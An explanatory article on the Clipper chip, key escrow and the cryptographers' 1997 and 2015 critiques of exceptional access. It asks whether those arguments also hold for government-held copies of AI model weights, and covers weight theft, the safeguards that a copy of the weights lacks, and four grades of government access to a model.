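# Key escrow and encryption backdoors as a precedent for government copies of AI model weights

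## What are key escrow, exceptional access and a government copy of model weights?

Key escrow means storing a copy of a decryption key with a third party, who releases it when the law allows. It is one form of exceptional access, which is any built-in way for a government to read encrypted data without the user's cooperation. Governments usually call this "lawful access" when a warrant or order authorises it. The US government proposed the best-known escrow scheme, the Clipper chip, in 1993, and cryptographers have argued ever since that such schemes weaken security for everyone who relies on the system.

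That argument may now also apply to AI models. Some governments run advanced models on their own classified machines, and a bill in the US Senate would let an agency demand a model's weights. Weights are the numbers set during training that, together with the code to run them, make up the model. A government copy is a full set of a developer's weights on systems that a state controls.

### Encryption keys and who holds them

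Encryption turns readable data, which cryptographers call plaintext, into a scramble that nobody can read without the right key. A key is a secret number. The scrambling method is usually public, since the same method runs on millions of devices, so the protection rests on the key. In symbols, decryption is a function D that takes a key k and scrambled data c and returns the plaintext m:

m = D(k, c)

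The decryption function has no input for who is running it or with what authority. Anyone with the right key gets the same result, whether they are the owner, a burglar or a police officer with a warrant.

Longer keys are harder to guess. *Security Is Not Enough* (Monteiro, 2026), a legal scholar's critique of the encryption debate, reports that US rules in the 1990s limited exports to keys of 40 bits (binary digits). Such a key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and a computer trying a billion a second would test them all in under 20 minutes. The Clipper chip had 80-bit keys, and testing all 2^80 values at the same speed would take about 38 million years. Guessing a long key in a well-designed system is therefore impractical, and an attacker does better to look for a stored copy.

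Keys also differ in how much data they protect. A session key protects a single call or connection, while a long-lived key may protect years of stored files. Many internet services delete each session key immediately after use, a practice called forward secrecy. *Keys Under Doormats*, a column by Neumann and 14 co-authors from computer science and security (2015), explains that with forward secrecy, a thief who breaks into the server and takes its key still cannot read earlier or later traffic.

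In practice, whether a government can read an encrypted message depends on who holds the keys. If the company that carries the message holds them, a court can order it to produce the plaintext. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient hold the keys, so the company cannot read the data it carries. According to the US National Academies' study *Decrypting the Encryption Debate* (2018), investigators can then no longer get the content through a court order to the provider. Monteiro dates the change to late 2014, when Apple, Google and WhatsApp announced default encryption that left them without the keys. Law enforcement agencies responded with new calls for exceptional access.

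### Escrow and hidden flaws

Escrow restores the government's access to the data by adding a keyholder, the escrow agent. *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1998) describes several designs. In the simplest, the agent stores the users' keys. In another, each message carries its own session key, locked with a second key that belongs to the agent. The agent then needs no database of users' keys, but its one key can unlock the session key of every message in the system. A third design divides the power of recovery among several agents. The general technique, threshold sharing, splits a secret among holders so that a set number of them must cooperate to recover it.

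According to Abelson and colleagues, these designs share two features that matter more than their differences. Each provides a path to the plaintext, outside the normal process of encryption and decryption, that a third party can use without the user's knowledge. Each also has a highly sensitive key, or a collection of keys, that somebody has to guard for a long time.

The second feature explains why an escrow agent is an unusual keyholder. Abelson and colleagues compare it with a certification authority, an organisation that vouches for people's identity online and never handles their secret keys. A thief who stole the authority's own secret could forge certificates, whereas one who stole an escrow agent's secrets might be able to read the data of every user the agent serves.

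Businesses also keep spare keys, and nobody objects when a firm stores one in a bank's safe deposit box. The data's owner controls that arrangement and knows when someone opens the box. Government escrow has to work at short notice and without the owner's knowledge. US regulations in the 1990s required access to keys within two hours, which is too fast for a safe deposit box.

People often use the word "backdoor" both for escrow and for a flaw hidden in a product. An escrow scheme is publicly disclosed, in law or by the manufacturer, and named bodies hold the keys and follow a procedure for releasing them. A hidden flaw is a weakness that somebody secretly plants. The usual example is Dual EC DRBG, a standard method for generating random numbers. Encryption software makes its keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys without a keyholder's help.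 After Edward Snowden leaked documents about US surveillance in 2013, commentators suspected that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, had planted such a weakness in Dual EC. According to Monteiro, the weakness could have exposed all the web traffic that relied on the standard encryption protocol.

Governments can also exploit flaws that nobody planted. The National Academies list this "lawful hacking" separately from laws that would require escrow, because the investigator uses a mistake already in the product and does not ask the manufacturer to add anything. A government copy of model weights is closer to escrow than to a planted or accidental flaw, because the developer knows the copy exists, a particular agency is responsible for it, and its safety depends on how well that agency guards it.

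### What model weights are and what a thief can do with them

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units, each connected to units in the next layer. Every connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. To produce an answer, a computer multiplies the input by the weights, layer after layer. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes, and the final values hold what the model has learned. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare.

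All that spending produces a file small enough to fit on an ordinary hard drive. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) contrast weights, which a developer can gather on a few guarded servers, with the know-how behind them, which is spread over code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Keeping the weights together makes them easier to protect, but it also means that a single successful theft can take all of them. The stolen weights may also reveal some of the methods that produced them.

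Running a stolen model takes far fewer resources than building one, and the thief does not need the training data, the training computers or the developer's consent. As with decryption, the calculation gives the same output whoever runs it. In a study of how to protect weights, RAND (2024), a US research organisation, named only two prerequisites. One is computing power, which it estimated would cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or roughly 750 words. The other is the architecture, the layout of the network before training. RAND considered the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, because it is a small piece of information that many employees need to know, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights anyway.

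Half a cent is a running cost, however, and a poor guide to the cost of getting suitable machines. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that the largest models take substantial computing power and technical skill to serve and modify. They were writing about open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, and concluded that the risk of misuse at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors. A thief would need the same computing power and skill, which would stop many individuals but not a foreign intelligence service.

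Whether a stolen model is more dangerous than the one the public uses depends on where its safeguards are. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and other software. Developers put safeguards in both. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's version. Training teaches the model itself to refuse harmful requests. Outside the model, monitoring detects attempts at misuse, and access restrictions limit the most dangerous capabilities to vetted users.

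The outer safeguards run on the developer's servers, so a copy of the weights does not include them. The developer also cannot suspend an account, correct a fault for all users at once or withdraw the model when someone else is running a copy. Tse and colleagues write that, for open-weight releases, controlling access, monitoring use and rolling back a release all depend on the developer still controlling the deployment. A copy does include the trained refusals, because they are part of the weights, but they are not secure against someone who can change the weights. Bengio and colleagues report that malicious users can undo safety training by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples they choose.

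Bengio and colleagues expect stolen weights to pose risks similar to those of open-weight models, possibly without any of those models' mitigations. For instance, a developer that plans to publish a model can remove dangerous material from the training data, but one that expects the public to use the model only through its servers has less reason to do so.

### Four grades of government access

*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) divides access to a model into what the developer shares, what the recipient may do with it (query, inspect, fine-tune or modify it) and who the recipient is. When the recipient is a government and the concern is theft, it also matters whose machines hold the weights. On that basis, there are four grades of access.

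| Grade | Where the weights are | What officials can do | Weights in state hands? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Developer's systems | Send requests and read the answers; sometimes fine-tune through an interface | No |
| Inspection at the developer's site | Developer's systems | Examine the weights and the model's internal workings under the developer's supervision | No |
| Dormant copy | State-controlled storage | Keep the weights, and load them later | Yes |
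| Running copy | State-controlled computers | Use, study and modify the model | Yes |

Hosted access covers several arrangements that Bengio and colleagues list separately: a chat application, a programming interface, and an interface through which customers can fine-tune a model without receiving its weights. In all of them the developer can keep records of use, refuse a request or end the service. Hosted access is enough for an agency that wants to use a model or test whether it will help with a cyberattack, but Tse and colleagues say that some research into how a model works internally requires direct access to the weights.

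Inspection at the developer's site can meet that need without creating a copy of the weights somewhere else. Officials work on the developer's machines and may not need the ability to copy the weights, and the developer controls what leaves the building. RAND notes that most uses of the weights do not require unrestricted access to read all of them, so a developer can route the work through interfaces that resist copying. Inspection still adds risk because it brings more people close to the weights.

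A dormant copy adds another location to secure. Because nobody needs to use it from day to day, an agency can keep it on drives with no network connection, encrypt it, and divide the key among several officials by threshold sharing. A running copy has less of this protection, because the processors need the weights in usable form and the users need a connection to the machines. RAND observes that constant availability limits how far a developer can isolate a commercial model. A classified network with no link to the internet eases the problem, but staff still need access to the model and administrators must maintain it.

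The difference between the second and third grades is who controls the machines. If a developer's engineers install a model on an agency's servers, that is a government copy even if the contract forbids officials to open the file. It is easier to move from a dormant copy to a running one than from the second grade to the third. A state that has the weights, the code and enough computers can start the model when it chooses, whereas a state with hosted access must first get the weights from the developer.

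### An escrowed key and a copied model

An escrowed key is valuable because it can decrypt messages and files. These belong to other people, who may never have dealt with the escrow agent, and a thief who has the key must still obtain the encrypted data. A government copy of model weights is valuable in itself, so a thief can steal it without obtaining any other data. The weights do not decrypt anybody's messages.

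The basic question is whether an argument about key escrow or exceptional access also holds for a government copy of model weights. It has three parts, which people often conflate: whether someone could steal the copy, whom a theft would harm, and what the government may do with the copy if nobody steals it.

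## How did the Clipper chip work, and why was it dropped?

The Clipper chip began as the US government's response to the TSD-3600D, a telephone encryption device that AT&T announced in 1992. The device plugged in between a telephone's handset and its base and encrypted calls to anyone with a similar device. It used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a published federal cipher with 56-bit keys, and nobody held spare keys for the government. Matt Blaze, a cryptographer who then worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, describes what happened in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011). Officials worried that criminals would use the devices to defeat wiretaps, so they persuaded AT&T to replace DES with a new NSA system that let the government decrypt calls. AT&T recalled the DES version, and in return for the change the government agreed to buy many of the new devices, which cost over $1,000 each.

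The White House announced the new system on 16 April 1993. It became a federal standard in February 1994, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, published the *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994). The standard covered unclassified voice, fax and data calls over the telephone network, and was voluntary for both federal agencies and private buyers.

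### The cipher, the keys and the access field

The fullest public account of the Clipper system is *Key Escrowing Today* (Denning and Smid, 1994). Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, reviewed the system for the government as an outside expert, and Miles Smid managed the escrow programme at NIST. The chip encrypted calls with Skipjack, a secret cipher that the NSA had designed (Denning and Smid, 1994). Skipjack encrypts data in 64-bit blocks with an 80-bit key, and the same key decrypts it. The key is 24 bits longer than a DES key, so trying every possible key takes about 17 million times as many guesses.

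The NSA kept Skipjack secret because anyone who knew the cipher could have built a product that used it without escrow, so manufacturers could get it only inside a tamper-resistant chip. To reassure the public, the government let a few outside cryptographers, including Denning, examine the cipher. They found no significant risk that it contained a trapdoor or that any known method could break it. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study that Congress had commissioned, noted that the reviewers had limited time and resources.

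Each call involved three kinds of key, all 80 bits long:

| Key | How many | What it encrypts | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session key (KS) | One per call | The conversation | The two phones, which agree on it when the call begins |
| Unique key (KU) | One per chip, fixed for the chip's life | The session key, inside the access field | The chip, and two escrow agents with one component each |
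| Family key (KF) | One for all chips | The whole access field | Every chip, and two "family key agents" with one component each |

Before the conversation starts, each chip sends the other a Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF) of 128 bits. The field contains the session key encrypted under the sender's unique key (80 bits), the chip's serial number (32 bits) and a checksum (16 bits), a short value that lets the receiving chip test whether the field is genuine. The chip then encrypts all of this under the family key. If E(k, x) stands for the encryption of x under key k, then:

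LEAF = E(KF, [E(KU, KS), serial number, checksum])

The field lets a wiretapper recover the session key, which the receiving phone already has. The family key opens the outer layer and reveals the chip's serial number, which the police use to request that chip's unique key. Only the unique key opens the inner layer, which contains the session key.

### Splitting a key in two

Each chip's unique key was split into two components, one held by NIST and the other by the Automated Systems Division of the Treasury Department, so no single agency held the key. The workstation that programmed the chips generated the key and one component at random, then combined them using exclusive-or (XOR) to get the other component. XOR compares two strings of bits and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. XORing the two components gives back the key.

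A four-bit key shows how this works:

| Item | Bits |
|---|---|
| Unique key | 1011 |
| First component (random) | 0110 |
| Second component (key XOR first component) | 1101 |

Suppose a thief steals the second component, 1101. The key is 0000 if the first component is 1101, and 1111 if it is 0010. Each of the 16 possible keys matches exactly one first component, and all first components are equally likely, so the thief knows no more about the key than before. Likewise, a thief with one 80-bit component still faces all 2^80 possible keys. Cutting the key into two 40-bit pieces would have been far less secure, because a thief with one piece would need to guess only the other 40 bits, which a computer can do in minutes.

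This is threshold sharing with two holders. Losing either component makes the key unrecoverable, so the escrow officers made four copies of each and stored them in separate safes. Splitting also protects a key only after the split, and whole keys existed on the programming workstation. The workstation stood in a high-security room where officers from both agents had to be present, and the officers ran a program to erase the key data after each session.

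### From court order to decrypted call

Denning and Smid describe the procedure as it stood in mid-1994. Suppose the FBI has a court order to tap the line of a suspect who uses a Clipper phone.

1. Investigators take the order to the telephone company, which normally sends the intercepted calls over a leased line to a government monitoring site.
2. If they suspect encryption, they route the calls through a Decrypt Processor, a PC with a special circuit board. Representatives of the two family key agents have loaded the family key into it. The machine opens the outer layer of each access field and displays the serial numbers of the chips.
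3. The FBI sends both escrow agents a certificate that states who is investigating, the legal authority for the tap, how long it lasts, and the serial numbers of the chip and the Decrypt Processor. A government attorney confirms that the tap is lawful.
4. At each escrow agent, two officers open a double-locked safe, copy the chip's component to a disk, seal the disk in a tamper-evident package and carry it to the monitoring site.
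5. The officers check the Decrypt Processor's serial number against the certificate, load their disks and type in the date when the tap expires. The machine combines the components into the unique key without displaying it.
6. The machine uses the unique key to decrypt the session key of each call, and the session key to decrypt the conversation. Both directions of a call share a session key, so the suspect's chip is enough to hear both sides. The investigators can also decrypt calls that they recorded while waiting for the disks.
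7. By the time the order expires, an investigator tells the machine to erase the unique key, and each escrow agent receives confirmation. If no confirmation arrives, the agents alert the Justice Department.

NIST planned to replace the couriers with encrypted electronic transfers to allow access within two hours. Erasing the unique key in the last step mattered because the key never changed. Anyone who kept it could decrypt the chip's later calls and any recordings of earlier ones. Denning and Smid list many safeguards against this and other abuses, but say they do not assess how well the safeguards would work.

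### The government's case

Officials saw three options, according to the National Research Council. They could do nothing and let strong encryption erode the power to wiretap, promote weak encryption that would leave businesses and individuals exposed, or promote strong encryption with escrow. They chose escrow because it offered users good protection against everyone except investigators with legal authority. They also hoped that a good escrowed product would reduce demand for products without escrow.

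Denning became the best-known academic defender of this policy. With Smid, she argued that court-authorised wiretaps had been essential in cases of organised crime, drug trafficking, fraud, public corruption and terrorism, and that encryption could keep investigators from listening to such conversations. In *Re: Dorothy Denning at it again* (1994), a reply to critics on a mailing list, she wrote that she expected the escrowed keys to have an "extremely high level of security", although she had not finished reviewing the escrow system. In a 1995 magazine interview quoted by Elon University, she said it would be "folly" to let technology completely override the ability to conduct surveillance, and safer to build the ability in and control its use through law and procedure.

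The Research Council agreed with part of this. Most telephone calls at the time were unencrypted, and an eavesdropper could tap one with a pair of clips at a junction box. A Clipper phone would have prevented that. Escrow could also discourage illegal police wiretaps, because an officer who needed a key had to ask two outside agencies for it and leave a record. Senior officials accepted that careful criminals would use something else, but they were aiming at careless ones, who would buy whatever was in the shops.

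However, a Clipper phone was less secure than the same phone without escrow, because it had another path to the conversation that someone might abuse. The council reasoned that splitting keys among several outside holders reduces this risk but still leaves more than having no outside holder. It also saw a conflict of interest in choosing the Treasury as an escrow agent, because the Treasury had authority to conduct some wiretaps itself. Both escrow agents ultimately answered to the president, so corrupt officials at the top could obtain both halves of a key.

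### Blaze's attack

Most early criticism of Clipper was about politics or the secret cipher. Blaze looked more narrowly at how the hardware forced people to send the access field. The NSA had given him a prototype of a plug-in computer card that used the same escrow method, and had agreed that he could publish what he found.

*Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) explains that a receiving chip will not decrypt anything until it has a valid access field for the current session key. The chip cannot check most of the field, because it does not have the sender's unique key and so cannot verify the encrypted session key inside. It can test only the field's 16-bit checksum. Because the checksum depends partly on the session key, a sender cannot reuse an old field, but can still try to guess one that passes the test.

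A 16-bit checksum has 2^16, or 65,536, possible values, so a random string of 128 bits has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. The sender can test random strings on their own card until one works, which takes 65,536 trials on average. Blaze measured about 38 milliseconds per trial:

65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 2,490 seconds ≈ 42 minutes

The sender then transmits the fake field with the message. The recipient's unmodified device accepts the field and decrypts the message normally. An investigator who decrypts the field with the family key finds a meaningless serial number and no usable session key.

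A 42-minute delay is too long for an ordinary phone call. Denning and Smid add that AT&T's phone had no external connection for testing fields and stopped waiting if a valid one did not arrive quickly. The delay is tolerable for email or stored files, and 60 cards sharing the work would find a fake field in under 45 seconds. Blaze also described faster methods for two people who both want to avoid escrow. In one, the sender omits the field and the recipient's device generates one for itself.

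The attack helped users evade key escrow but did not let anyone listen to their calls. Blaze pointed out that removing the access field arguably made a conversation safer, since it closed off one means of attack. NIST made the same distinction between evading escrow and eavesdropping in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, issued on the day in June 1994 that the *New York Times* put the story on its front page. The statement added that government researchers had known that a determined user could defeat the access feature, and that such a user would find it easier to buy a device without escrow.

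The Clipper standard was voluntary, and its flaw threatened wiretaps rather than callers' privacy. Later accounts often blur these facts. *From Clipper Chips to Claude* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026), a law firm's article that treats the chip as a precedent for disputes over AI, describes Clipper as a mandatory backdoor with a "fundamental cryptographic flaw".

The weakness could also be fixed. Blaze suggested lengthening the checksum to 32 or 64 bits, which would make guessing much slower or infeasible but would have required redesigning chips and products. Denning and Smid expected the production cards to pause or lock after too many failed attempts.

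### Why Clipper failed

Blaze thinks his paper may have hastened Clipper's end, but that key escrow would probably have failed without it. Opposition was already broad. The campaign group Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility gathered more than 50,000 signatures on an online petition telling President Clinton that even a voluntary scheme would reduce privacy and slow innovation. The government adopted the draft standard even though almost all the public comments opposed it.

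Many critics also doubted that the scheme would stay voluntary, though the administration said it had no plans to ban other encryption. In August 1995, the Electronic Privacy Information Center obtained government documents about Clipper. According to *Clipper (The Escrowed Encryption Standard)*, a university course page, the documents showed that the FBI had concluded in 1993 that Clipper could succeed only if the law prohibited the alternatives.

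The commercial problem was harder to fix than the checksum. Monteiro puts the price of a chip at $15 to $25. That was modest for a $1,000 phone, but by the 1990s a software company could add encryption to a product at almost no cost per copy. Clipper needed special hardware because its escrow feature depended on a secret cipher, which a skilled programmer could have extracted from software.

US companies also expected foreign customers to reject a product that let the US government, but not their own, decrypt their calls. American buyers of secure phones gained nothing from the escrow either. The National Research Council observed that businesses may want spare keys for stored files but have little need to recover an old phone call, so it thought people were unlikely to adopt escrow for communications voluntarily on a large scale.

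Sales fit that explanation. By early 1996 AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 of its secure phones, including models without the Clipper chip. Monteiro reports that the Justice Department acquired 9,000 of the Clipper version. If both figures are right, the department accounted for 60% to 90% of the total. AT&T was the only company ever to produce a full product based on the chip, according to Blaze. The related computer cards had a larger market inside government, where the NSA sought 750,000, mainly for military messaging.

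The Research Council's 1996 report was a further setback, particularly because some critics had expected the panel, which included many former intelligence and law enforcement officials, to side with the government. The panel accepted that encryption would hinder some prosecutions. But it wanted escrow to be only one part of the response, and recommended that the government first explore escrow for its own uses. It also opposed the widespread use of secret ciphers, because outsiders cannot test them, and called for looser export controls on encryption.

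By then the government had moved to a second version. In July 1994 Vice President Al Gore offered to work with industry on a voluntary escrow system that could run in software, use a published cipher and let private companies hold the keys. Draft rules in 1995 would have let companies export software with keys of up to 64 bits if an approved agent held copies of the keys. Products that met the rules could not exchange encrypted data with products whose escrow feature had been disabled. Opponents called the plan "Clipper II", and the industry did not support it either.

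An international agreement might have answered the complaint about foreign customers, since every country's products would then have had escrow. The United States tried and failed to write escrow into the Wassenaar Arrangement, a non-binding agreement on exports of sensitive technology. It tried again at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, but only France and Britain supported the proposal. By the end of the decade the US government had given up on escrow. The NSA published Skipjack in 1998, and NIST formally withdrew the standard in 2015.

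The damage that officials had predicted did not come quickly. Blaze cites federal wiretap statistics for 2010, when investigators encountered encryption in 6 of 3,194 cases and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. Those figures predate the spread of default end-to-end encryption after 2014, so they are weak evidence about investigations today.

### No known leak

Nobody ever found a flaw that exposed Clipper-encrypted calls, as Monteiro acknowledges in an article critical of exceptional access. The chip is therefore weak evidence that escrowed keys leak. It failed because few people wanted to buy it, many distrusted the government's intentions, and the access feature was easy to avoid, all problems that a scheme could have even if its keys were safe.

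The clean record is also weak evidence that the safeguards worked. When Denning and Smid described the system in 1994, the escrow agents had not yet released any operational keys. Few phones were ever in use, so a thief would have gained little from stealing the keys. Blaze worried about a successful scheme, whose growing database of keys would attract more capable attackers every year. The Research Council thought that only operating experience could show whether the risks were significant, and Clipper ended before it could provide much. The 1997 report on key recovery had no Clipper breach to cite, and based its case on what any such system would have to do.

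## What exactly did the cryptographers argue in 1997 and 2015?

Eleven cryptographers and computer scientists wrote the 1997 report after a meeting at Sun Microsystems in California that January. They included Whitfield Diffie, who had created public-key cryptography with Martin Hellman in 1976; Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption system; and Matt Blaze, who had found the flaw in Clipper's access field. They reissued the report the next year as *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, & Trusted Third Party Encryption* (1998). All eleven also co-wrote *Keys Under Doormats* in 2015 with Matthew Green, Susan Landau, Michael Specter and Daniel Weitzner.

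The 1997 group was responding to a more ambitious plan than Clipper. Under US export regulations issued in December 1996, the plan was for encryption products worldwide to use escrow. According to Abelson and colleagues, officials wanted covert, round-the-clock access to both live communications and stored data. The US deadline for providing access was two hours, and a British proposal allowed one.

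The group examined these requirements rather than the details of particular products, so its argument covers any design that meets them, whether one agent holds whole keys or several hold parts. Some of the argument might not apply if a government asked for less. The group concluded that escrow systems are "inherently less secure, more costly, and more difficult to use" than the same systems without escrow. It took no position on any bill, and asked the public to weigh the drawbacks against the benefits.

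### The claim that investigators were "going dark"

The 2015 report responded to new demands. Monteiro traces the phrase "going dark" to a 2011 warning by the FBI's general counsel, Valerie Caproni. FBI director James Comey made the phrase famous in October 2014, a month after Apple announced default encryption on its phones. In *Going Dark*, Comey (2014) defined the problem as having the legal authority to obtain communications but often lacking the technical ability to do so.

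Comey described two difficulties. The first was that most of the companies that now carry messages fall outside the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, a 1994 law that makes telephone carriers and broadband providers build wiretapping into their networks. The second was the default encryption that Apple and Google were introducing for stored data. Comey asked for a "front door" that companies would design in from the start and investigators would use only with a court order, and he denied that he wanted a backdoor. He wanted legislation to hold all communications companies to the same standard, but offered no technical design. In January 2015, after the *Charlie Hebdo* murders in Paris, British Prime Minister David Cameron said that Britain must not allow a means of communication that the government could not read even with a warrant.

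The evidence for the claim was thin. Comey described cases in which phone data had helped convict a murderer in Louisiana and clear several teenagers of a rape accusation in Kansas, but he acknowledged that investigators had got into the phones in all of them. The cases show that phone evidence is valuable, but not how often encryption keeps it from the police. Comey said locked devices were becoming more common but gave no count.

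Landau (2015), in *Thoughts on Encryption and Going Dark*, reported that the Manhattan district attorney's office encountered 74 locked iPhones in a year when it conducted about 100,000 investigations. That is fewer than one per thousand investigations, although many of those investigations must not have required searching a phone. Schneier (2015), in *Another Salvo in the Second Crypto War (of Words)*, recalled that an FBI director in the 1990s had cited the Mafia boss John Gotti to illustrate the danger of encryption, although the surveillance used to convict Gotti came from a bug in a room. Schneier, who signed both the 1997 and 2015 reports, inferred from the lack of data that the data would not support the government's case, but it could equally mean that nobody had collected any.

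The FBI had also been wrong before. In 1992 one of its technical units forecast that within three years investigators would understand at most 40% of their wiretaps, and perhaps none. Neumann and his co-authors observe that surveillance instead became more effective. Whittaker (2024), the president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, suggests a reason in *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s*. She argues that internet companies began collecting huge amounts of personal data for advertising, and governments could get it from them. If she is right, the failed forecast is a poor guide to the effect of end-to-end encryption, which prevents companies from reading some of the data they used to hand over.

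### A stolen key and old messages

*Keys Under Doormats* makes three main technical objections to exceptional access. One is that it would force companies to give up forward secrecy, the deletion of each session key after use.

In the older method, each recipient has a long-term pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt data with the public key, but only the matching private key can decrypt it. The sender encrypts a message with a random session key, encrypts the session key with the recipient's public key, and sends both. Suppose a spy records a company's encrypted email for a year, then steals the company's private key. The spy can decrypt every recorded session key and read the whole year's email.

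With forward secrecy, the two devices work out a session key together and never send it. Diffie and Hellman's method shows how. Two people, Ann and Ben, publicly agree on the numbers 5 and 23. Ann secretly picks 6 and Ben secretly picks 15. Each raises 5 to the power of their secret number, divides by 23 and sends the other the remainder:

Ann sends 5^6 mod 23 = 8

Ben sends 5^15 mod 23 = 19

Each then raises the number they received to the power of their own secret number, and both arrive at the same key:

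19^6 mod 23 = 8^15 mod 23 = 2

An eavesdropper sees 5, 23, 8 and 19. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows a practical way to work out the key from them with an ordinary computer. After the conversation, Ann and Ben delete 6, 15 and 2. The long-term keys are now used only to prove who is at the other end, so a spy who steals them on 31 December cannot read any of the year's recordings. To read later messages, the spy has to interfere with each conversation as it happens, and can no longer do this once the company discovers the theft and replaces the keys.

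Escrow would restore the weakness that forward secrecy removes. If each message carries its session key, encrypted so that the escrow agent can read it, Ann and Ben can still delete their own copies of the key. But the spy's recordings contain another copy, which anyone with the agent's private key can decrypt. Neumann and his co-authors concluded that every known method of third-party escrow was incompatible with forward secrecy.

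How much a thief could read depends on how far back the government wants to look. According to the report, if the police need access to a year of old messages, a year of messages is at risk. An escrow agent that changed its key every month and destroyed the old one would expose less, but could not help the police read older messages.

Sharing a key can also let someone forge messages. Many services use authenticated encryption, in which one temporary key is used both to hide a message and to prove that nobody has altered it. Anyone else who holds that key can write a message that appears to come from the sender. Using separate keys for the two jobs would avoid this, but it would double the computing work and give programmers more chances to make mistakes.

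### More parts and more flaws

The second objection is that an access system adds many parts, and each may contain a mistake. In the 1997 account, an escrow agent that received a request would have two hours to confirm the officer's identity, the court order, the target and the dates, recover the key, send it securely and keep a record. The request could come from any of more than 17,000 US law enforcement agencies. Abelson and colleagues point out that an attacker who stole an officer's electronic signature key could use it to forge requests for other people's keys, without having to break any encryption.

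"The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption" counted more than 800 encryption products in 1997. By 2015, according to "Keys Under Doormats," hundreds of thousands of developers would have had to add and test an access feature. The feature would also be harder to test because police would use it secretly.

The 2015 report's best-known example is Heartbleed, a simple programming error in OpenSSL, the encryption software behind about two-thirds of websites. It went unnoticed for two years and left 17% of websites open to data theft. OpenSSL had no government access feature, so Heartbleed shows that ordinary encryption is hard to build, but not how much risk such a feature would add. A closer precedent is the weak encryption that US export rules required in the 1990s. Web software kept supporting it for compatibility long after the government relaxed the rules in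 2000, and researchers were still finding security holes it had caused in 2015.

The 1997 group also cited the flaws in Clipper, which the NSA had designed, as a sign of how difficult escrow is. But Blaze's attack on Clipper exposed nobody's calls, so it is weak evidence about whether access features leak.

### Keys worth stealing

The third objection is that access creates a few targets worth a great deal of effort to attack. Someone who stole an escrow agent's key could read the messages of all the agent's users, whereas without escrow an attacker has to break into one person's device or one company's servers at a time.

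How much a thief could gain depends on the design. Abelson and colleagues note that a system in which the agent has a single key is easy to build and check, and that several commercial products of the time worked almost this way, but stealing that key would expose everything. An agent could instead have a separate key for each user, but this requires a more complicated system for creating and distributing keys. Splitting each key between two agents at least doubles the cost, and somebody still has to combine the parts quickly, which creates a whole key that a thief could steal.

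Neumann and his co-authors wrote that the demand for rapid access would make it impractical to split keys or keep them offline. Whether it would depends on how rapid the access has to be and how many requests there are. Clipper's escrow agents split keys and kept them offline, but on a very small scale.

The thief may also be an employee, acting from greed, conviction or fear of blackmail. The 1997 group warned that whole agencies might misuse the keys, for instance to help their own country's companies. A private escrow agent might go bankrupt or be bought by a customer's competitor and still be able to decrypt years of old data. The 2015 report supported these warnings with examples of breaches of wiretapping systems and government databases.

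### Which countries would get access?

The July 2015 version of *Keys Under Doormats* suggested that jurisdiction might be the greatest obstacle to exceptional access. Neumann and his co-authors asked whether a British company whose messaging app has users in China must give access to the Chinese police. German and French companies might refuse products that the US government could decrypt, just as US exporters had expected foreign customers to refuse Clipper. The US and Chinese governments might both want the keys to messages between their countries, and there might be no escrow agent that both would accept.

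National rules would also leave gaps. A requirement to install an FBI key on every phone sold in the United States would not cover phones that visitors bring in, which are likely to matter in terrorism cases. Border guards could install keys on arrival, but then American travellers would have to let other countries' guards put software on their phones. Criminals could also get their encryption from a country that did not cooperate.

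Other governments have since made such demands. Monteiro reports that Britain ordered Apple to disable end-to-end encryption for data in its iCloud storage service, and that Apple withdrew the feature there. Russia required providers to be able to decrypt messages, a requirement the European Court of Human Rights found disproportionate in 2024. Neither country was copying a US law, because the United States had not passed one. The cases support the forecast that many governments will want access, but not the idea that other governments would refrain if the United States did.

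### The case in six premises

Neither report sets out its case as a numbered argument, but together they rely on six premises.

| Premise | Kind of claim | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A means of access works for whoever obtains it | Engineering fact | Whether the thief can also get the encrypted data |
| 2. It must be kept ready for frequent use by many people | Depends on scale | How many agencies want access, how often and how fast |
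| 3. It adds complexity to every user's system | Engineering fact that it adds parts; forecast that serious flaws will follow | How many products must change, and how well people test them |
| 4. One theft exposes very many people | Depends on scale | How many users one key or one agent covers |
| 5. The damage is hard to undo | Engineering fact for data that a thief has already copied | How far back the stolen key reaches |
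| 6. Other governments will demand the same | Forecast | Politics and trade |

Premise 1 is the strongest because it follows from how decryption works. The law can limit who may use Comey's "front door", but anyone who has the key, including a thief, can decrypt the data.

If premise 2 holds, theft is more likely, because a key that people use every day is harder to guard than one in a safe. It is also the easiest premise for a government to weaken, by accepting slower or rarer access. The 1997 group doubted that this would be enough, and wrote that few systems could work securely on such a scale even with a day to respond.

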